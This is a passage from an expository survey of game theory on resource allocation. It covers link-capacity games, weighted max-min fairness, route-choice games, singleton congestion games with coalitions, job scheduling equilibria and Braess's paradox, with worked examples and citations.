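
which depends only on the flow's rate relative to its weight. If link $l$ fills at level $\rho_l$, the flows that it freezes all have $x_r/v_r=\rho_l$ and so have the same marginal value. The flows that other links froze earlier have $x_r/v_r\le\rho_l$, because levels never fall. Their marginal value to link $l$ is therefore at least as high.

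Link $l$ would gain if these earlier flows were faster, but the links that froze them will not allocate them more capacity. Link $l$ can only move capacity to the flows it froze itself, and it would have to take that capacity from flows whose marginal utility is at least as high. Since utilities are strictly concave, any such move lowers its payoff. In the example, an extra unit of capacity is worth 1/5 to link 2 on the shared flow and only 1/95 on its local flow, so link 2 cannot gain by cutting the shared flow.

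A link may never fill because other links have frozen all its flows. It then cannot raise the rate of any of these flows, so it gains nothing by changing its shares.

### The result is strongly Pareto-optimal

As in the first section, the proof goes through the players one at a time, here in the order in which the links fill. The first link gets the highest payoff possible in the game, since it divides its full capacity optimally among its flows and no other link slows them. Strict concavity makes this split unique, so any profile that gives the first link the same payoff must give its flows the same rates.

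With these rates fixed, the second link again has a unique best way to divide its remaining capacity. Continuing in this way fixes every flow's rate and therefore every link's payoff. Any profile that left no link worse off would have to produce the same rates, so no profile dominates this one.

Together, the two arguments show that the result is a super-strong equilibrium, though Gąsior and Drwal do not point this out. Suppose that a group of links changes its shares and none of its members loses. Any flows that were frozen before the group's first member filled were frozen by links outside the group, which still hold them at their old rates. That member's old split is therefore still its only best one, so the rates of its flows stay the same. The same is then true of the member that filled second, and so on, so no member gains.

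However, all this assumes that the links outside the group keep their final shares. A link may be able to gain by misleading the others during the earlier rounds. Suppose that link H has plenty of capacity and carries flow R and three flows $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, with logarithmic utilities and equal weights. The other flows and links are as follows:

- R shares a link of capacity 2 with a flow P.
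- P also crosses three links of capacity 2.2, and shares each of them with a different flow $S_i$.
- Each $S_i$ shares a link of capacity 2.6 with $Q_i$.

The algorithm gives R and P a rate of 1 each, each $S_i$ a rate of 1.2 and each $Q_i$ a rate of 1.4. If H falsely reported that it was full and froze R at 0.9, P and each $S_i$ would get 1.1 and each $Q_i$ would get 1.5. This would raise H's payoff from 1.01 to 1.11. The new rates are also an equilibrium, because every flow crosses at least two links and no link can speed up a flow alone.

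### Weighted max-min fairness

The algorithm produces the weighted max-min fair allocation with weights $v_r$, which differs from the max-min fair allocation of the previous section only in that it compares the ratios of the flows' rates to their weights. The allocation is fair in this sense because the link that froze any flow $r$ is full, and no flow on it has a higher ratio than $r$. Increasing the rate of $r$ would therefore reduce the rate of another flow whose ratio is no higher.

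The standard way to compute such an allocation is progressive filling, which *Routing Games with Progressive Filling* (Harks, Hoefer and colleagues, 2013) traces to a textbook by Bertsekas and Gallager. The flows' rates all start at zero and rise together, each at a constant speed equal to the flow's weight. When a link fills, the rates of the flows using it stop rising and the others continue. In the example with capacities 10 and 100, all three rates rise to 5, which fills link 1, and the third flow's rate then rises alone to 95.

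Jose, Ibanez and colleagues (2019) note in *A Distributed Algorithm to Calculate Max-Min Fair Rates Without Per-Flow State* that there is always exactly one max-min fair allocation. This also holds with weights, so the two procedures must give the same allocation. They differ in the order in which they freeze flows. Progressive filling freezes the flows on the link with the lowest level in the whole network, while the iterated algorithm can freeze those on any link with the lowest level among its neighbours. Jose and colleagues analyse a version of filling that freezes the flows on all such links at once, which can save many rounds.

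The max-min fair allocation is also strongly Pareto-optimal for the flows, because each flow crosses a full link, where one flow can gain only if another loses. But the allocation need not be the flow optimum.

In the previous section's row of $L$ links with equal capacity, the algorithm gives half of every link to the long flow if payoffs are uniform and weights are equal. With ten links and $\gamma=1/2$, this is the outcome that leaves the flows' welfare 23% below its maximum. With path-length payoffs, the long flow's weight is $v_r=L^{-1/\gamma}$ and it gets a fraction

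$$\frac{1}{1+L^{1/\gamma}}$$

of each link, which is exactly the flow optimum. But in the previous section's ten-link example with a single local flow, they lead the algorithm to rates of 2 and 4 instead of the optimal 5 and 1.

Network operators already use max-min fairness. *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* describes several methods, including a form of filling for traffic that can take multiple paths, and reports their deployment in a large wide-area network.

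Jose and colleagues also show how links can find max-min fair rates without synchronised rounds. Each flow sends a control packet back and forth along its path, carrying the rates that the links currently offer. In an existing algorithm called Fair, each link stores the lowest rate that the other links offer to each of its flows, and recalculates its own offer when a packet arrives. If an offer is temporarily low, later packets correct it.

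Storing an 8-byte number for each of a million flows would take up 8 megabytes of a switch's limited memory. Jose and colleagues' own algorithm, s-PERC, needs only 8 bytes per link, and they prove a bound on how many packet round trips it needs to find the exact rates. They designed it for ordinary max-min fairness, in which all flows have equal weight.

### When links disagree about the flows

In Gąsior and Drwal's game, a flow has the same weight for every link that it crosses. The algorithm can fail without this assumption. Suppose that flows A and B both cross two links of capacity 1, and that the links' payoffs are

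$$Q_1=0.8\log x_A+0.2\log x_B,\qquad Q_2=0.2\log x_A+0.8\log x_B .$$

Link 1 offers 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B, and link 2 offers 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B. Each flow gets the smaller of its two offers, 0.2, so each link uses only 0.4 of its capacity. Neither link is full, so neither freezes its flows, and the next round repeats the same offers. The cycle argument fails because link 1 makes the lower offer to B and link 2 makes the lower offer to A, so neither link has the lower level for both flows.

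This game has efficient equilibria. If both links give $x$ to A and $1-x$ to B, neither link can speed up a flow by itself, so they are in equilibrium. For $x$ between 0.2 and 0.8, this equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal, since a higher $x$ raises link 1's payoff and lowers link 2's. At $x=0.5$, each link has a payoff of $-0.69$, compared with $-1.61$ where the algorithm stalls.

The links could reach an efficient equilibrium if only one of them changed its offers to match the other's. But the link that changed would end up at the equilibrium that is best for the other, so each has an incentive to wait. If both changed at once, their offers would conflict again. This matters in practice because Gąsior and Drwal interpret a link's payoff as its operator's income, and two operators may well earn different amounts from the same flow.

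The isoelastic form of the utilities is less important, although Gąsior and Drwal assume it in their proof that some link always fills. With any strictly concave utilities, a link splits its capacity so that all its unfrozen flows have the same marginal value. If all links value each flow in the same way, the link with the highest marginal value offers the least to every flow and must fill. The rest of the argument works as before, but the shares are no longer in fixed proportions.

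### Experiments

Gąsior and Drwal tested the algorithm on randomly generated networks. Each flow crossed each link with probability 1/2, capacities ranged from 10 to 100 megabits per second, and $\gamma$ was 0.5. In a network with 5 links and 8 flows, the rates stopped changing after 3 iterations, and four of the flows got higher rates than under the one-step rule. With 100 links and 200 flows, the algorithm took 6 iterations with path-length payoffs and 7 with uniform payoffs. The flows' total utility was about 5% below the flow optimum in both cases.

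Gąsior and Drwal conclude that the algorithm needs few iterations whatever the size of the network, but the low numbers are partly due to how they generated the networks. Each link carries about half of all flows, so when a link fills, it freezes about half of the remaining flows. It takes three halvings to go from 8 flows to one, and seven or eight to go from 200 to about one. Real paths usually cross only a small part of a network. In a long chain like the three-link example above, with each link much larger than the one before, the algorithm needs as many rounds as there are links.

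They compare their results with two methods for finding the flow optimum:

- **Gradient method.** Each link sets a price that rises when its flows try to use more than its capacity, and each source chooses its rate given the total price along its path. Gąsior and Drwal report that a fast version by Beck, Nedić and colleagues (2014), in *An O(1/k) Gradient Method for Network Resource Allocation Problems*, takes about 1,000 iterations to come within 5% of the optimum on a 5-link network.
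- **Newton method.** This method also uses the curvature of the utilities to choose better steps. For the version by Wei, Ozdaglar and Jadbabaie (2010), in *A Distributed Newton Method for Network Utility Maximization*, Gąsior and Drwal give a figure of about 100 iterations, each more expensive than one of their own.

Both methods can take much longer to reach higher accuracy. On 50 random networks with 50 links and 20 sources, Beck and colleagues needed an average of 61,430 iterations to meet their stopping conditions. Wei and colleagues needed an average of 924 on networks with 15 links and 8 sources, counting the inner steps of each iteration.

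The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the gradient method converges to the flow optimum and the Newton method can come very close to it, but the iterated algorithm stops at the max-min fair allocation. Second, although that allocation was within 5% of the optimum in these networks, the row of ten links shows that the gap can be much larger.

An iteration also means different things in different methods. In the gradient method, it is one exchange of prices and rates between links and sources. In the iterated algorithm, every source has to raise its rate until it reaches a limit, which could take far longer on a real network. In a test network, Jose and colleagues found that TCP, the internet's standard protocol for controlling sending rates, took about 400 round trips to divide a link's capacity fairly after they added a second flow.

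Gąsior and Drwal acknowledge that their prototype left out technical details of real networks. In particular, they say that detecting saturated flows from measured rates needs care because the rates fluctuate.

### When users choose their routes

Harks and colleagues study games in which the players are the users rather than the links. Each user chooses a route, progressive filling then sets the rates, and a user's payoff is its own rate. Rates may rise at speeds that vary over time, as long as no rate falls and each would grow without bound if no link filled.

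They prove that every such game has a strong equilibrium, and that users eventually reach one if groups keep changing their routes in ways that benefit all their members. The proof lists the times at which the users' rates stop rising, from earliest to latest. Suppose that a group changes its routes and every member gains. Let $t^*$ be the earliest time at which any member's rate stopped rising under the old routes.

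1. Every member now stops later than $t^*$, so no link that the group now uses is full at $t^*$.
2. The other links carry no more traffic up to $t^*$ than they did before.
3. Users who previously stopped at or before $t^*$ therefore stop no earlier than they did, and those who stopped after $t^*$ still do so.
4. At least one member who stopped at $t^*$ now stops later, so the first entry in the list that changes must increase.

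The list can never return to an earlier state, and there are finitely many combinations of routes, so the changes must end.

A strong equilibrium of this game need not be strongly Pareto-optimal. Suppose user 1 can choose between a link of capacity 1 and a link of capacity 2, while user 2 can only use the larger one. If they share the larger link, each gets a rate of 1. User 1 has no reason to move to the smaller link, because its rate would still be 1, but moving would raise user 2's rate to 2.

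With constant speeds, however, at least one strong equilibrium is always strongly Pareto-optimal. One such equilibrium is the choice of routes with the greatest list of stopping times, where lists are compared by the first entry in which they differ. No group of users can gain by changing routes, since that would produce a greater list. No other choice of routes can dominate this one either, because some user would then stop later and nobody earlier, which would also produce a greater list.

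Unlike the capacity game, this game may have no super-strong equilibrium. For example, suppose user 1 can choose between two links of capacity 2, while user 2 can use only the first and user 3 only the second. User 1 gets 1 on either link. Whichever link user 1 chooses, the other user on that link would benefit if user 1 moved.

Efficient equilibria can also have low total rates. Harks and colleagues consider $n$ users whose rates all rise at the same speed. Each user chooses either one link of capacity $n$ or one of $n-1$ links of capacity slightly below 1. Users always get at least 1 on the large link, so they all choose it and their total rate is $n$. This is the only equilibrium, and it is strongly Pareto-optimal because anyone who left the large link would get less than 1. But if each user took a different link, the total would be almost $2n-1$, which for ten users is almost 19 instead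 of 10.

Harks and colleagues prove that when all users have the same speed and the same possible routes, the highest possible total is at most $2-1/n$ times the total in the best equilibrium. If users have different sets of routes, this ratio can grow in proportion to the number of users.

If a designer can choose the speeds, an allocation that maximises the total can be made an equilibrium. Harks and colleagues set each user's speed equal to its rate in such an allocation, so that all rates stop rising at time 1. No group can then gain by changing routes, because by the argument above nobody outside the group would lose, and the total would exceed its maximum.

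For the ten users, this means giving one user a speed of 10 and the others a speed just below 1. If a slow user joined the fast one on the large link, it would get only about 0.91, so it stays where it is. The method achieves the higher total by treating one of ten identical users far better than the rest. The designer must also find the best allocation first. Harks and colleagues show that even coming close to it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every network.

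## When each player picks one resource

In many games, each player uses exactly one resource, as when a driver chooses a car park or a program chooses a server. Let $c_i(e,\ell)$ be player $i$'s cost on resource $e$ when $\ell$ players use it. Costs can differ between players, but for now we assume they never fall as $\ell$ rises.

An equilibrium of such a game can be worse for every player than another outcome. Suppose player 1 is on resource A and player 2 is on B, each with a cost of 2. If either moved alone, they would share a resource and each would have a cost of 3, so this is an equilibrium. But if they swapped resources, each would have a cost of only 1.

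### At an equilibrium, only swaps can help a group

Let $s$ be an equilibrium, and suppose some players change resources so that everyone who moves pays strictly less. If the load profile changed, some resource $e$ would have more users than before, and at least one of them, player $i$, would be a newcomer. The load on $e$ would be at least $\ell_e(s)+1$, so player $i$ would now pay at least

$$c_i(e,\ell_e(s)+1)\ \ge\ c_i(s).$$

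The inequality holds because $s$ is an equilibrium. But then player $i$ has not gained, which contradicts the assumption. The load profile therefore stays the same.

Every resource must then receive as many players as it loses. If we follow a player to its new resource, then follow someone who left that resource, and so on, we eventually return to a resource we have already visited. The deviation therefore consists of closed loops in which each player takes the next one's place. Players who don't move have the same loads and costs as before, so at an equilibrium a group can't gain by making outsiders worse off.

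The profile after such a swap is again an equilibrium. Every mover has a lower cost than before the swap, and moving to any other resource, including its old one, would give it a cost at least as high as its cost before the swap. Each swap also lowers the sum of the players' costs, so the swaps must eventually stop, and they do so at a strong equilibrium with the original load profile. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber observed this in 1997.

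All this depends on each player using a single resource. A player who uses several might accept more crowding on one in return for less on another.

### The matching test

Hoefer and Skopalik use this argument to check whether a given equilibrium $s$ is strong. They draw a graph with the players on one side and $\ell_e(s)$ slots for each resource $e$ on the other. A line joins each player to every slot of its current resource, and of any other resource where it would be strictly better off at the current load. A perfect matching assigns each player its own connected slot, so it describes a profile with the same loads in which every player who switches resources is strictly better off.

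One perfect matching always exists, the one where nobody moves. The test looks for others by running once for each player, each time deleting the lines that let that player stay and searching for a perfect matching among the remaining lines. If no run finds one, $s$ is a strong equilibrium. The test for weak Pareto-optimality deletes the lines to current resources for all players at once and searches for a perfect matching just once. Matching algorithms are fast, so both tests take polynomial time.

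Finding an improvement doesn't guarantee that the result is a strong equilibrium. Suppose three players are alone on A, B and C, and that sharing costs each user 4:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Player 3** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If players 1, 2 and 3 start on A, B and C respectively, each has a cost of 3. Moving to B, C and A would lower everyone's cost to 2, and rotating again would lower it to 1. Hoefer and Skopalik avoid these intermediate steps by giving each line between a player and a slot the player's cost in that slot, then computing a perfect matching with the lowest total cost. In the example, this matching gives everyone a cost of 1.

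The result is always a strong equilibrium. If a group could still improve on it, the new profile would also be a perfect matching in the original graph, because each player would either be on its original resource or have a lower cost than it originally did. The new profile would then have a lower total cost, which is impossible because the result already minimizes total cost. The sum of the players' costs serves only to find an equilibrium. Weighting the costs by any positive numbers would also produce a strong equilibrium, though perhaps a different one.

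The method starts from an equilibrium. Igal Milchtaich proved in 1996 that the players can reach one from any profile in at most $mn(n+1)/2$ individual moves, where $m$ is the number of resources. With ten players and five resources, that is at most 275 individual moves, followed by one joint move to a strong equilibrium.

### Ties and strong Pareto-optimality

The proof that loads cannot change shows that a newcomer to a more crowded resource never gains, but the newcomer may be indifferent. If indifferent players are willing to move, the loads can change.

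For example, let each player's cost equal the load on its resource. Player 1 can use A or B, player 2 can use only A, and player 3 can use B or C. Suppose players 1 and 2 are on A and player 3 is on B. Player 1 has cost 2 and would still have cost 2 on B, so this is an equilibrium. It is also a strong equilibrium, because player 1 can gain only if player 3 leaves B, and player 3 already has the lowest possible cost. But if player 3 moved to C and player 1 moved to B, all three players would have cost 1. The matching test misses this improvement because the loads on A, B and C change from $(2,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$.

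This difficulty does not arise if no player ever has the same cost on two different resources. A player who moves from an equilibrium to a resource that becomes more crowded is then strictly worse off. So if a group deviates without hurting any of its members, the load on every resource must stay the same, and every member who moves must strictly gain. Every strong equilibrium is therefore super-strong, and a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists.

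A strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium also exists, with or without ties, if all users of a resource have the same cost, even if players have access to different resources. Each profile gives a list of the players' costs from highest to lowest, and two lists are compared by the first entry in which they differ. The profile with the lowest list is strongly Pareto-optimal, because any profile that dominated it would have a lower list. It is also an equilibrium. Suppose a player with cost $x$ could move to a resource where its cost would be $y<x$. The move raises costs only for the players already on that resource, and their cost would also be $y$. Fewer players would then have cost $x$, and no additional player would have cost $x$ or more, so the list would be lower, which is a contradiction.

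The same reasoning, applied to the members of a deviating group with the highest costs, shows that the profile is also a strong equilibrium. Harks and colleagues (2009) show more generally that strong equilibria exist whenever group improvements lower a list of this kind. For games in which every player can use every resource, Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) remark in a footnote to *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion* that it is easy to show that an equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient in the strong sense.

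The list argument fails when players have different costs on the same resource, because a newcomer who pays little may impose a high cost on someone else. If there are also ties, it may be impossible to turn a dominated equilibrium into an efficient one by improvements that hurt nobody. Take four players with these costs:

| | On A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2** | the load | the load | 9 |
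| **Player 3** | 1 if alone, otherwise 6 | the load plus 1 | 9 |
| **Player 4** | 1, 2, 4 or 5 for loads of 1 to 4 | 9 | 3 |

Suppose players 1 and 2 are on A, player 3 is on B and player 4 is on C. Their costs are 2, 2, 2 and 3, and no player can lower their own cost by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. If players 1 and 2 moved to B and player 3 moved to A, player 3's cost would fall to 1 and the other costs would not change. The resulting profile is the only one that dominates the equilibrium, but it is not an equilibrium, because player 4 would join player 3 on A to lower their own cost to 2, which would raise player 3's cost to 6.

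This game does have a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium, with players 1 and 4 on A and players 2 and 3 on B. The costs there are 2, 2, 3 and 2. However, player 3 has a higher cost than in the dominated equilibrium, so moving from the dominated equilibrium to this one is not a Pareto improvement.

With only two resources and costs that strictly increase with load, any profile that dominates an equilibrium is also an equilibrium. If the loads stay the same, this follows as it did for swaps. If the load on A rises, it rises by exactly one, and everyone now on A must have come from B and have the same cost as before. Returning to B would leave that cost unchanged. The players on B have costs no higher than before, and A is more crowded, so they have no reason to move either. Repeated improvements therefore lead to a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium. No published theorem appears to settle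 whether such an equilibrium always exists with three or more resources, player-specific costs and ties.

### Groups fixed in advance

Even with identical resources, a super-strong equilibrium may not exist. In *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games*, Feldman and Tennenholtz give an example with three players and two resources, where each player's cost equals the load on its resource. In equilibrium, two players share one resource and the third is alone. If one of the two who share joins the third player, its cost stays at 2 and its former partner's falls to 1. The two former partners can therefore deviate as a group, although the third player's cost rises from 1 to 2. The equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal but not super-strong.

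Feldman and Tennenholtz respond by dividing the players into fixed, non-overlapping groups, such as the employees of different firms, and allowing only these groups to coordinate. A profile is a partition equilibrium if no group can change its members' choices so that at least one member gains and none loses. This is a Nash equilibrium if each player is a group of one, and a strongly Pareto-optimal profile if all players belong to one group. For other partitions, a partition equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, since a group may prevent a member from making a move that would benefit that member but hurt another.

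They prove that a partition equilibrium exists for every division into groups if costs strictly increase with load and either the resources are identical or there are only two. They also prove existence when groups have at most two players. Anshelevich, Caskurlu and Hate later proved that with strictly increasing costs, there is always a profile that is both a partition equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. These results assume that every player can use every resource and that all users of a resource have the same cost.

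But the profile may not be strongly Pareto-optimal. In *On Existence of Equilibrium Under Social Coalition Structures*, Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2019) construct a game in which no profile has all three properties. The game has 2,001 resources and 14,052 players in six equal groups. Their proof uses Anshelevich and colleagues' description of equilibria. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest possible value of the highest cost in the game, and let a resource's quota be the largest load at which its cost is at most $\alpha$. In this game, every resource costs exactly $\alpha$ at its quota. A profile is an equilibrium if at least one resource is at its quota and every other resource is either at its quota or one player short of it.

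The resources are one large resource $x$ with a quota of 53, a thousand $y$-resources with a quota of 8, and a thousand $z$-resources with a quota of 7. The quotas add up to 15,053, so in equilibrium 1,001 resources are one player short. Among these, $x$ would be the most expensive, then the $y$-resources, then the $z$-resources. With two players fewer than its quota, however, $x$ would be cheaper than any of them. The argument has three steps:

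1. **Strong Pareto-optimality makes most $z$-resources full.** If $x$ were full, its users could trade places with those of two resources that are one short, leaving $x$ with 51 players. This would hurt nobody and help everyone then on $x$. So $x$ must be one short. If eight or more $y$-resources were full, a similar exchange between $x$, seven full $y$-resources and eight $z$-resources would also bring $x$ down to 51 and hurt nobody. So at most seven $y$-resources are full, and at least 993 $z$-resources are.
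2. **Some group has many members on full $z$-resources.** These hold at least 6,951 players, so one of the six groups has at least 1,159 members there. Since there are only a thousand $z$-resources, two of these members must share one.
3. **That group needs more members than it has.** If it had no member on some $y$-resource that was one short, one of the two could move there at no cost to itself and relieve the other. If it had exactly one member there, that member could trade places with the two and pay less. The same holds for $x$. The group must therefore have at least two members on each of at least 994 resources, which makes 1,988. With the 1,159 others, it would need 3,147 members, but it has 2,342.

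With identical resources, this conflict disappears. One method is to line up the players so that each group stands together, then assign them to the resources in turn, returning to the first resource after the last. The loads then differ by at most one, and each group's members are spread evenly enough that they cannot gain by rearranging themselves. In the three-player example, if players 1 and 2 form a group, they go to different resources and player 3 joins player 1. Moving player 1 would hurt player 2. Caskurlu and colleagues prove that this method works for any set of groups that each stand together in the line, including single players and the group of everyone.

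Caskurlu and colleagues (2020) extend the result to identical resources that only some players can use. They compare profiles first by how evenly each profile spreads all the players, then by how evenly it spreads each group.

If groups overlap, a profile that satisfies all of them may not exist. *On efficient computation of equilibrium under social coalition structures* (Çaşkurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya, 2020) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, even with two identical resources and groups of two. Suppose there are $2k+1$ players. The two members of a group cannot both be on the more crowded resource, because one of them could switch without loss and help the other. The less crowded resource, which has at most $k$ players, must therefore include someone from every group. Deciding whether $k$ players can cover all the groups is a version of vertex cover, a well-known hard problem.

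### Jobs of different sizes

In the job scheduling game, each player is a job that chooses a machine, and its cost is the time the machine takes to process all the jobs that chose it. Identical machines have the same speed. Related machines have different speeds, so job $k$ of size $p_k$ takes time $p_k/s_i$ on a machine of speed $s_i$. On unrelated machines, the processing time can depend arbitrarily on both the job and the machine.

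In all three cases, all jobs on a machine have the same cost, so the list argument applies and a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists. The list must contain the jobs' costs, not the machines' processing times. In Epstein and Kleiman's example of two jobs on machines of speeds 1 and 2, the jobs' costs are $(2,2)$ if both use the fast machine and $(2,1)$ if they separate, so comparing costs selects the efficient equilibrium, where they separate. The machines' times are $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$ respectively, so comparing times would select the dominated equilibrium.

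On identical machines, Epstein and Kleiman prove that every equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal. Their proof rests on a fact about related machines: if one schedule dominates another, the machines it uses have a greater total speed. To see why, divide each job's size by its cost $c_k$ and add up the results. If machine $i$ has jobs of total size $L_i$, each of them costs $L_i/s_i$, so

$$\sum_k\frac{p_k}{c_k}=\sum_{i\text{ in use}}\frac{L_i}{L_i/s_i}=\sum_{i\text{ in use}}s_i .$$

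If no cost rises and at least one falls, the left-hand side increases, and so must the total speed on the right.

If all machines are in use, the total speed cannot increase, so no schedule dominates the current one. If an equilibrium on identical machines leaves a machine empty, every job has a machine to itself, because a job that shared one would move to the empty machine. Each job then has its lowest possible cost.

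On related machines, an equilibrium can be dominated only if some machine is empty. In that case, Epstein and Kleiman show that the equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal exactly when no job that shares a machine could move to the fastest empty machine without increasing its cost. Aumann and Dombb proved that every equilibrium on related machines is weakly Pareto-optimal.

Strong Pareto-optimality does not guarantee a good schedule overall. A common measure of overall quality is the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes. Suppose two identical machines have jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. If the two large jobs share one machine and the two small jobs share the other, the makespan is 4. This is an equilibrium, since a large job would still have a cost of 4 if it moved. Pairing each large job with a small one would reduce the makespan to 3, but it would raise the small jobs' costs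 from 2 to 3.

The table shows the price of anarchy for $m$ machines, defined here as the largest possible ratio of an equilibrium's makespan to the smallest makespan.

| Machines | All equilibria | Weakly Pareto-optimal | Strongly Pareto-optimal | Strong equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | $2-\frac{2}{m+1}$ | the same | the same | the same |
| Related | of order $\frac{\log m}{\log\log m}$ | the same | the same | of order $\frac{\log m}{(\log\log m)^2}$ |
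| Unrelated | unbounded | 2 if $m=2$, otherwise unbounded | $m$ | $m$ |

The best equilibrium always has the smallest possible makespan, because the profile with the lowest list of costs also has the lowest highest cost.

For related machines, Epstein and Kleiman show that a known bad example is strongly Pareto-optimal. A small version has 16 machines:

| Number of machines | Speed | Jobs on each | Size of each job | Time |
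|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |

Moving every job to a machine of the next lower speed, one job per machine, would reduce the makespan from 3 to 2, but the jobs of size 2 would then take 2 instead of 1. No other schedule dominates the original one, because a better schedule would have to use an empty machine, and every job would take longer there than it does in the original. Continuing the pattern makes the ratio as large as we like, but the ratio grows slowly, and reaching 5 requires almost ten million machines.

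On unrelated machines, the choice between weak and strong Pareto-optimality matters much more. Suppose each of three jobs has a different favourite machine, where it takes time 0.01, and takes time 1 on the other two. If job 1 is on its favourite machine and jobs 2 and 3 are on each other's, the makespan is 1. No job gains by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium, but it is weakly Pareto-optimal only because job 1 cannot do better. If jobs 2 and 3 swapped places, the makespan would fall to 0.01.

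A strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium cannot be this bad. Let $T$ be the smallest possible makespan, and order the machines by how long they take. The least busy machine takes at most $T$, since otherwise every job would finish sooner in the optimal schedule. Each machine also takes at most $T$ longer than the one before it. Suppose instead that some gap were greater than $T$. No job above the gap runs on a machine below it in the optimal schedule, because such a job would take at most $T$ there and could gain by moving there now. The jobs above the gap could therefore switch together to their machines in the optimal schedule, where each would finish by time $T$. All of them would gain and no other job would be affected, which contradicts strong Pareto-optimality. The busiest of the $m$ machines therefore takes at most $mT$.

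Epstein and Kleiman also show that the bound is tight. With three machines, let job 1 take 0.99 on machine 1 and 1 on machine 3, job 2 take 1.98 on machine 2 and 1 on machine 1, and job 3 take 2.97 on machine 3 and 1 on machine 2. No job can run on its remaining machine. The makespan is 2.97 if each job uses the machine with its own number, but it would be 1 if each job used its other permitted machine. Job 1 already has its lowest possible cost, so any change that makes no job worse off must leave it alone on machine 1. Job 2 therefore cannot move there, so job 3 cannot move to machine 2.

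Epstein and Kleiman prove that deciding whether an equilibrium on unrelated machines is Pareto-optimal is co-NP-complete, for both weak and strong Pareto-optimality, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. They construct two-machine games in which a schedule better for everyone exists exactly when a given list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums.

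### Machines with an activation cost

If users share the cost of opening a resource, a higher load can make each of them better off. Feldman and Tamir (2009), in *Conflicting Congestion Effects in Resource Allocation Games*, study jobs that can open as many identical machines as they like, at a cost of $B$ per machine. Each job pays the load on its machine plus a share of $B$ in proportion to its size. On a machine with load $L$, job $j$ of size $p_j$ therefore has a cost of

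$$c_j=L+\frac{p_j}{L}\,B .$$

For example, if $B=12$ and jobs of sizes 1 and 2 share a machine, their costs are $3+4=7$ and $3+8=11$.

Feldman and Tamir prove that this game always has a pure equilibrium. To find one, they work out how many machines to open, then take the jobs from longest to shortest and put each on the least loaded machine. If the jobs on a machine split $B$ equally instead of in proportion to size, there may be no pure equilibrium.

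The formula implies that a job gains by leaving a shared machine for a new one exactly when the load exceeds $B$. If the jobs' total size is at most $B$, all of them sharing one machine is therefore an equilibrium, but it can be very inefficient. With a hundred jobs of size 1 and $B=100$, each job's cost is 101 on a single machine, but would be 20 on ten machines with ten jobs each. The ten-machine arrangement is also an equilibrium, and it is strongly Pareto-optimal because no job of size 1 can have a cost below 20.

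With up to three jobs, a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium always exists, but with four there may be none. Starting from an equilibrium, almost any rearrangement of three jobs puts one of them where it could have moved alone, so that job loses unless there is a tie. The only exception is when three jobs on separate machines all move onto one machine. If none of them loses, their total size is at most $B$, and each would have gained by joining just one of the others, so they were not in equilibrium. A tie matters only when all three jobs share a machine and their total size is exactly $B$. That equilibrium is dominated, but moving the largest job to its own machine gives another equilibrium, which is strongly Pareto-optimal.

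Four jobs of size 1 with $B=7$ are enough for a counterexample:

| Jobs on each machine | Cost of each job |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.75 |
| 3 and 1 | 5.33 for the three, 8 for the one |
| 2 and 2 | 5.5 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 5.5 for the two, 8 for the others |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 8 |

A job that is alone on a machine always lowers its cost by joining another machine in use, so no equilibrium has a job on its own. Two machines with two jobs each are not an equilibrium either, because a job that moves from one to the other cuts its cost from 5.5 to 5.33. The job left behind would then have a cost of 8, so it moves too, and all four jobs end up on one machine. No job gains by leaving, since its cost on a new machine would be 8. This is the only equilibrium, and each job's cost there is 5.75, compared with 5.5 if the jobs split into pairs. The equilibrium is therefore not even weakly Pareto-optimal.

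The circular-swap argument doesn't apply here because a job's cost falls from 8 to 5.33 as the load rises from 1 to 3, so a player who leaves a machine can raise the cost for the one who stays. The same happens for any $B$ between 6 and 8. The loss in this example is under 5%, and Feldman and Tamir prove that the highest cost in the best equilibrium is at most $5/4$ of the lowest value it could take.

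## When players choose routes through a network

A driver's route usually consists of several roads, and a data connection usually crosses several links. The swap argument of the previous section applies only when each player uses a single resource, so it fails here. Groups of players can gain by spreading differently over the network, even if all players are identical.

### Braess's paradox

Dietrich Braess published the best-known example in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from O to D through either U or V. The roads from O to U and from V to D are narrow and take $x/100$ minutes when $x$ drivers use them. The roads from U to D and from O to V are wide and always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers take each route and every trip takes $20+45=65$ minutes.

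Now suppose a one-way road opens from U to V, and driving along it takes no time.

| Route | Minutes if the drivers split evenly between the old routes | Minutes if everyone uses the new road |
|---|---|---|
| O–U–D or O–V–D | 65 | 85 |
| O–U–V–D | about 40 | 80 |

A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so a narrow road followed by the new one is always faster than a wide road. Every driver therefore takes O–U–V–D whatever the others do, and every trip takes 80 minutes. This equilibrium is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, because the drivers could still split as before and take 65 minutes each. They don't, because any one driver could then switch to O–U–V–D and cut their own trip to about 40 minutes.

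The even split is strongly Pareto-optimal in the new network. In any profile that dominated it, someone would still use a wide road, because all drivers would be slower if everyone took the new road. That driver's narrow road could carry at most 2,000 drivers, or the trip would be slower than in the split. At least 2,000 others would then take the other old route, whose narrow road could also carry at most 2,000. Those drivers would fill it, so no one could take the new road, which requires using both narrow roads. The profile would therefore be another even split, with the same travel time for everyone.

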